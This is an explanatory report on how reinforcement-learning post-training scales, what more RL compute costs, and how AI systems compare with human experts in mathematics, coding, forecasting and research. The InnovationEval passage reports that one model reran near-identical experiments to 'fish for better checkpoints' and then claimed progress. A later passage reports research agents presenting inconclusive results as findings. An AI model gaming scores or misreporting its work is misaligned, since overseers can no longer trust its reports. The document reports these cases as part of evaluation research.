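*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* gives a more detailed picture of the effect of model size. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the test loss $L$, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, and found that

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N} .$$

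$N$ is the number of parameters, and $E(N)$ sets the overall level of the loss for a model of that size. The learning efficiency $k(N)$ determines how quickly errors fall as compute grows. It rises with model size but can't exceed $K_{\max}$.

For the base models, one set of fits gave a $K_{\max}$ of 0.135 and an $N_0$ of 13.1 billion parameters. With these values, ten times as much compute removes about 10% of the remaining errors for a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for one with 32 billion and 23% for one with 72 billion, and would remove 27% for an infinitely large model. Larger models learn more from the same increase in compute, but a 32-billion-parameter model already has most of this advantage. When compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute.

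The formula predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results well from the smaller models' results. It also fitted a family of Llama 3 models, although their scores were lower.

Long training runs like those of Khatri and colleagues repeat the same problems many times. In the Qwen2.5 study, repeating problems up to 25 times worked well. Improvements in mathematics carried over to other mathematics tests but hardly at all to programming or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

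Taken literally, the formula implies that errors will fall towards zero if training continues for long enough. That conflicts with the asymptotes in the ScaleRL study, but the experiments cover different parts of training. The Qwen2.5 runs lasted about 100 steps, or roughly one pass through the problems. Khatri and colleagues excluded about that much early training from their fits, and their longest run had 7,400 steps. The Qwen2.5 paper's appendix also presents an S-shaped formula that has a minimum loss for each model size and fits the same data well.

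### The straight-line alternative

Several groups described their results in 2026 with a simpler formula:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}}) .$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, $b$. Researchers call this a log-linear law because the score forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Microsoft AI (2026) designed MAI-Thinking-1's reinforcement learning to produce "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Meta reported a similar trend for its Muse Spark model.

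A log-linear law is consistent with the sigmoid, because a short middle section of an S-shaped curve is almost straight. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the straight line as an approximation to the sigmoid in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small language models on human chess games, then on examples of chess reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs ended before the curve had clearly bent, so the researchers used the straight line. They could estimate asymptotes only for models with 20 million parameters, the smallest they trained with reinforcement learning.

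These experiments show that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on pretraining. Models that were better at predicting moves in human games reached higher puzzle scores with the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had learned from more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. For the 20-million-parameter chess models, the asymptote also rose with the quality of pretraining. A developer can therefore raise the asymptote by improving the base model, without changing the reinforcement learning.

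For the 20-million-parameter models, the share of compute that had to go to reinforcement learning to get the best pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. In the larger models, however, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, and more pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

### Why the bend is hard to see in advance

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fitted curves were often almost identical. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other run, which started from the same base model but also included 5,000 programming problems, began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on most of the tests.

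Neither law gave better forecasts in both runs, even over such a short range. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and for the average across five benchmarks, but less reliable for programming and planning. This was a harder test of forecasting than the ScaleRL study's because the benchmarks were not drawn from the training problems.

The fitted asymptotes were also unstable. On MATH500, the asymptote for the mathematics-only run was 1.0, the highest value the researchers allowed. For the run with programming problems, the asymptote on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps, even though the model and its scores were the same. Cheng and colleagues say that their fits "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

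The earlier worked example shows the cause of this instability. The table compares the curve from that example with a second sigmoid, which also starts at 0.20 but has an asymptote of 0.80, a midpoint of 20,600 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 0.86. The last column gives values from a straight line through the first curve's scores at 2,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Asymptote of 0.61 | Asymptote of 0.80 | Straight line |
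|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.282 | 0.284 | 0.282 |
| 5,000 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.344 |
| 10,000 | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| 100,000 | 0.573 | 0.677 | 0.609 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.606 | 0.779 | 0.814 |

Between 2,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours, the three forecasts never differ by more than one percentage point, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. By a million GPU-hours, they differ by as much as 21 points. The early data can't determine the curve's asymptote, midpoint and steepness all at once, because a higher asymptote can produce the same early scores as a lower one if the midpoint comes later and the curve rises less steeply.

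The straight line has to fail eventually, because by 10 million GPU-hours it predicts a pass rate above 100%. But this doesn't show whether the pass rate will level off at 0.6 or 0.8. If an expert scored 0.65 on the same problems, one sigmoid would predict that the model never catches up, while the other would predict that it overtakes the expert before 100,000 GPU-hours.

The gap between the two sigmoids grows to about two points at 20,000 GPU-hours and seven at 50,000. A developer who stopped at 10,000 would therefore have to use several times the original compute to find out which forecast was right.

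## How much more reinforcement learning developers can afford

Even when more training would keep improving a model, developers benefit only if they can pay for it. In 2024, they spent so little on reinforcement learning that using ten times as much barely changed their total spending. Forecasters have since disagreed about when such increases would stop being cheap and how much progress would slow after that.

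### The end of tenfold jumps

In a 2025 forecast for Epoch AI, Josh You expected tenfold increases in reasoning training compute to end once it reached the scale of the largest training runs. He thought this might happen within a year. His evidence for the pace of growth was an OpenAI chart indicating that o3 had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, which was released four months earlier.

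OpenAI hadn't published how much compute either model used, so You looked at other reasoning models for clues:

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning (operations) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

The Nvidia and Microsoft models were first trained on other reasoning models' traces, which probably reduced the reinforcement learning they needed. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore a better basis for estimating how much reinforcement learning o1 used, and it roughly matched o1 on benchmarks. R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million.

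The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 170 times as much. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, a 170-fold gap would close in about 11 months.

xAI apparently reached equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning much sooner, with Grok 4, launched in July 2025. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord interprets a chart xAI presented at the launch this way. Writing in October 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

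The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. If the figure covers every stage of training, reinforcement learning for these models can have grown at most a little over 100-fold from DeepSeek-R1's level. At the pace between o1 and o3, it would have grown about 100,000-fold.

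OpenAI also paused its large increases in total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It thinks OpenAI could have scaled up the later stages of training further, but that competition left too little time, so price was not yet the main obstacle.

You was therefore probably right that the tenfold jumps would soon end, although the exact share of reinforcement learning in most leading models isn't public. He also suggested that progress might slow down afterwards, but it didn't. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, and Epoch AI fits the whole period with a straight line. You had acknowledged that progress might not slow, because data and algorithms could also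 improve.

### Training compute against thinking time

Ord's forecast was more pessimistic. He compared what developers gain from more reinforcement learning with what they gain by letting a finished model think for longer, meaning that it writes more tokens before it answers. His argument starts with two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1:

1. Both charts plot AIME scores against compute. One varies the compute for reinforcement learning and the other the compute for thinking. Each covers roughly a hundredfold range on a logarithmic axis.
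2. With 100 times as much thinking, the score rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
3. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase.
4. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. To go from 20% to 80% takes two of them with thinking and four with training, which is a factor of 10,000.

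The last step involves some rounding. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much training compute. But OpenAI's chart from the launch of o3, which used another version of AIME, supports Ord's rule of thumb. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold.

The same rule implies that ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as much thinking. Ord found this ratio when he compared o1 with o3, which had ten times the training. He also found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the comparison can't confirm it.

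Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in thinking, which is three tenfold steps. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many steps, or a factor of a million. This figure is much less certain than the factor of 10,000 because it combines two rough conversions.

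### What the next tenfold increase costs

Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs $r$ units. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten multiplies the total training cost by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}.$$

The result depends heavily on how large $r$ already is:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total before | Total after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
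| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% (parity) | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, which gave users a much better model for about 9% more training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the same tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten.

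Ord estimates that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling their total training costs. If reinforcement learning now makes up half the total, the next millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000. Ord rounds this up to a million and calculates that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips it used for Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, then use five years' worth of the world's electricity to run them.

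A single tenfold increase in reinforcement learning could still be worthwhile. If a developer has spent one unit each on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the increase costs 9 more units. By Ord's conversion, users could get the same improvement by having the model think three times as long, which would add twice the current cost of running it. More training is cheaper if the developer expects to spend over 4.5 units on running the model, or 2.25 times what it has spent on training. For the next tenfold increase, the threshold is 45 units.

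Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them, so one more increase may well have been worthwhile. He expected there might be another jump beyond GPT-5, followed by the end of cheap scaling. Developers would then have to rely on longer thinking, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. When a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, more thinking often seems a better use of compute than more training. But reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of thinking. It does so largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so these new abilities are expensive to use at first.

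The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, however. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five per year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

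Some of this fall in prices comes from smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Epoch AI warns that such models tend to be more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Even so, falling prices are a good answer to Ord's worry that running costs will stay high permanently. They don't show that developers can afford the next capability, because the trend covers only capabilities that models already had.

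The reply also questions the slopes on which Ord's forecast depends. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. In the ScaleRL study, the improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute. If the leading developers achieved a similar improvement, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 30 points on AIME instead of 15, and the required increase would fall from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

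That is a large change for one revision of the method, and it shows how unreliable the 10,000 figure is. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it was still a tiny part of the budget. But the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show how much steeper the curve became for leading models. A steeper curve also changes what the developer gets for 5.5 times the money, but not the costs in the table.

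### The same pretraining, a much higher score

At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data that at first seem to settle how much reinforcement learning contributes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Less than two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), did the same for Anthropic's models.

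Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens, the same penalty as in fine-tuning. For the unseen text, OpenAI used code from its own codebase. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

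Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect this number, so two models with equal loss but different abilities must differ in what happened after pretraining. OpenAI's models include a striking case:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's own index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
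| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The often-quoted scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports. On Epoch AI's own index, the difference is 18 points instead of 22. On both indexes, o3 is far ahead of GPT-4o, although their loss is practically the same. It is also about ten points ahead of GPT-4.5, which had clearly better pretraining. Before reasoning models, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about six points a year, so OpenAI's 18-point gain in 11 months equals about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

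Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. (The two companies' losses aren't comparable with each other.)

This is strong evidence that later stages of training can greatly improve a model without better pretraining. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the amount of reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI also had time to collect new problems, build better graders and improve its algorithms. o3 also produces much more reasoning before it answers. In an earlier analysis of the first reasoning models, Ord attributed most of the gain to this longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning helped somewhat when the length of reasoning was fixed, but it mainly let models make good use of reasoning traces about 30 times as long.

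The loss figures also have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. This shouldn't affect comparisons between GPT-4o and o3 much. But OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen code for the test, and Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be a measurement artefact.

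The gains of 2026's better models can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the same data show that their pretraining improved too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

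Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, which counts against part of Ord's forecast. He had written that pretraining had stalled, which would leave developers able only to let models think for longer once reinforcement learning became too expensive. Kaplan attributes recent gains in capability mostly to better algorithms rather than more compute. Outsiders can't check his explanation from OpenAI's chart, which plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead.

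### One acceleration per company

Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up from 6 to 14 points a year around the time reasoning models arrived, so reinforcement learning may have contributed. But the exact timing is uncertain, and an earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Epoch AI also cautions that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write reasoning traces and use more compute for each answer. One of the four measures it examined, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits. If so, the gains from training depend on which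 problems developers choose as well as how long they train.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI had accelerated in 2024. Its models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and so determined the overall trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. After speeding up, each company continued at a steady new pace.

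Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI agents to write code and do research. Nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI. Nobody had attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

Epoch AI's scores are compatible with the timing in nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic's best score rose by 23.5 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about 13.5 points a year. It rose another 12.5 points by the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 23 points a year. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points above its predecessor. The explanation therefore requires a long delay between Anthropic's first use of reinforcement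 learning for reasoning and its use on a large scale.

Better pretraining is another possible cause, since Anthropic's loss fell quickly in 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) looked at Anthropic's internal scores and suggested that they jumped once with the Mythos models and then followed a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few models, the data fit several explanations.

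People with better access haven't been able to settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How much of the progress compute can explain

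To isolate the effect of training compute, a developer would have to change only the length of training and keep the base model, problems, algorithm and thinking time fixed. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 keeps only the quality of pretraining roughly fixed, and the index trends keep nothing fixed.

A rough calculation can indicate whether compute alone could have driven recent progress. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 after ten times as much reinforcement learning. Attributing the whole gain to the extra compute is generous, but if that were right, and each later tenfold increase added another 4.4 points, we could estimate how much compute later gains would have required. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.4 points higher than o3, so matching it would have taken 3.5 more tenfold increases, or about 3,000 times as much reinforcement learning as o3 received.

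If o1 used as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1, then o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and 3,000 times that is almost 2 × 10²⁸. This is nearly 200 times the limit that McCandlish gave for most of 2026's Claude models, or about 100 times if calculated with Anthropic's version of the index. Fable 5 may be one of the exceptions to that limit, but it would hardly exceed it by this much. The starting figure is only an estimate, and index scores are uncertain by a point or two, but errors of this size would not explain the discrepancy. Most of the gain must have come from better base models, problems and algorithms, or from longer thinking.

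Grok 4's results also suggest that a large amount of reinforcement learning isn't enough by itself. If Ord reads xAI's chart correctly, Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Yet it scored 146.9, about the same as o3, which came out three months earlier and probably used a much smaller share of its compute for reinforcement learning.

Developers find improvements to data and algorithms through experiments that also use compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Josh You had warned that such experiments might cost far more than the training run itself. Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, but he still considers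 compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The 5.5-fold increase in Ord's table would be a heavy burden for a developer that relied on longer training alone, but the size of the research budget may matter more for one that keeps finding better methods.

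## Where trained models have passed human experts and where they have not

By December 2026, AI systems had settled mathematical questions that people had worked on for decades. But the best models still did most freelance projects worse than the professionals originally hired to do them.

### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

AI has most clearly beaten humanity's best results where a computer can check the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for $n$ yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying all combinations takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods were known, but according to the hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above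 zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no such constant exists.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a Lean proof came with the result and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI released its work. Systems from two companies therefore reached a result that no person had, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

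Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in December. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Claude's five-page paper constructs a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

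A release by OpenAI on 6 October gives a better idea of how often the systems succeed than famous cases like these. According to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*, it contained 722 papers in 372 groups of results, and OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each failure used as much compute as each success, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours per success, which is still very little for a new mathematical result.

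A problem can be open without the best mathematicians having tried to solve it, so some of the 372 groups may answer questions that a specialist could have settled in a few weeks. The invariant subspace problem is stronger evidence because many capable people had attempted it. AI has not solved some other famous problems, including P versus NP, which was still open in early December. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

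### Coding, forecasting and machine learning experiments

METR compares models with skilled people on tasks that take the people minutes, hours or days. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the people tested, so they have passed or nearly passed the first bar, the typical professional.

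The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them after allowing for errors in the human times, which changed the speed at which horizons double by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR's original method also ignores people's failed attempts. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then look harder for people.

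A long time horizon on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam looks at data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to models. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with the length forecasters would expect from the models' benchmark scores. The expected length is 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Part of this gap may arise because the expected lengths are extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements. However, OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

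Forecasting is one of the few areas where models have been compared with a selected team of people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gave ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems the same questions about events from May to August 2026, with each group scored as a team. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) counts as a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Luck plays a part in any single contest, so the tie is better evidence of where models stand than the Cup result.

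Models have also beaten experts at planning machine learning experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human researchers on eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. A separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

A model's multiplier is the amount of computing the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the multiplier would be 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

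The experts had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The model had to beat the best expert attempt on each task, but with only about three experts per task, the best was probably not the best in the field. The experts also couldn't use AI to plan their experiments, as a working researcher would. The result places Opus 5.5 above a skilled professional working alone, and perhaps near the second bar.

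Human researchers kept one advantage. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for progress.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis. A project counts as a success if the result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

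A score of 41.3% is closer to the typical professional's level than it looks. If two equally good freelancers did the same project and ties counted as success for both, each would succeed at least half the time. A model that matched professionals would therefore score 50% or somewhat more, depending on how common ties are. Fable 5.2 is still below that level on average.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average. A report can meet two-thirds of the criteria and still be unusable, so this score isn't the share of tasks the models finished. In an earlier trial, one of Epoch AI's researchers tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

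### Research projects

Leading models score well over 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of short, difficult science questions, but they do much worse on long physics projects. FrontierPhysics, introduced in November 2026, tests them on 56 physics research projects that they must carry out from start to finish. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) lists a top score of 33.3%, by Fable 5.2, followed by 27.4% for Opus 5.5 and 26.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores show that most of the projects are still too hard for AI. However, BenchFlow, the company behind the benchmark, compares only AI models there, so the scores don't show how a physicist would do with the same time and tools.

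Two studies of AI research do compare models with humans. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI describe InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The target was SDPO, the self-distillation method described earlier. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

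On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by adapting older methods. Its method also slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved only 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It repeated nearly identical runs until one happened to score well, then claimed progress. In its working notes, it wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

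The models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one. Newer models had apparently seen the SDPO paper during pretraining, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without crediting it. It still fell short of the published result. Fable 5 also fell short, even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

InnovationEval is a demanding test because it compares models with SDPO, a successful published method, rather than with the work of a typical professional. Many competent researchers would also fail to invent a method as good on request. SDPO's gains have also been hard to reproduce on new problems, so a model that matches its scores has not necessarily made a lasting advance.

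Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a less sharply defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

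The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got inconclusive results and presented them as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They left more than half of the money unspent.

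Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were low enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with some of them.

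### Does success follow checkability?

If reinforcement learning drives the gains, models should do best where a grader can check answers cheaply and accurately. The results broadly fit:

| Task | How an answer is checked | Best result against people |
|---|---|---|
| Open mathematical problems | A proof checker | New results that no person had found |
| METR's coding tasks | Known answers or automatic scores | Usually as good as skilled testers, or better |
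| TasteVal experiments | An automatic score, usually within ten minutes | Better than the best of a few experts |
| Forecasting | The event itself, weeks or months later | Level with ten professionals |
| Inventing a training method | Scores that vary between training runs | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Freelance projects | Human judgment | As good as the professional's work in 41% of cases |
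| Research papers | Expert reviewers | Rejected |

Epoch AI also found that progress has sped up in recent years mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much elsewhere. Models did poorly on METR's harder-to-grade tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

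But models don't succeed at every task whose results can be checked. A proof checker could verify a solution to P versus NP, yet the problem remains unsolved, and about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI tried produced no result. Models have also failed at inventing training methods, even though anyone can measure whether a new method raises a score. One likely reason is that each check requires a training run, which is slow and expensive, and the result depends partly on chance. A proof checker gives a definite verdict with little computation. Models seem to succeed where checks are precise and need few resources, and a score without those qualities may not help much.

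Models have also succeeded at some tasks that can't be checked quickly. Nobody can grade a forecast until the event happens, although developers can train on past questions if the outcomes aren't already in the model's pretraining text. Freelance projects need human judges, but the best score on them rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. METR's staff rated models' best designs for new tests "clearly below the bar" in 2025 and Opus 5.5's best "borderline above the bar". Training on checkable tasks may have taught models skills that help with this work, such as using software or correcting their own mistakes. Developers may also have found better ways to grade it. Progress on tasks without an automatic check has been faster than one would guess from the low scores alone.

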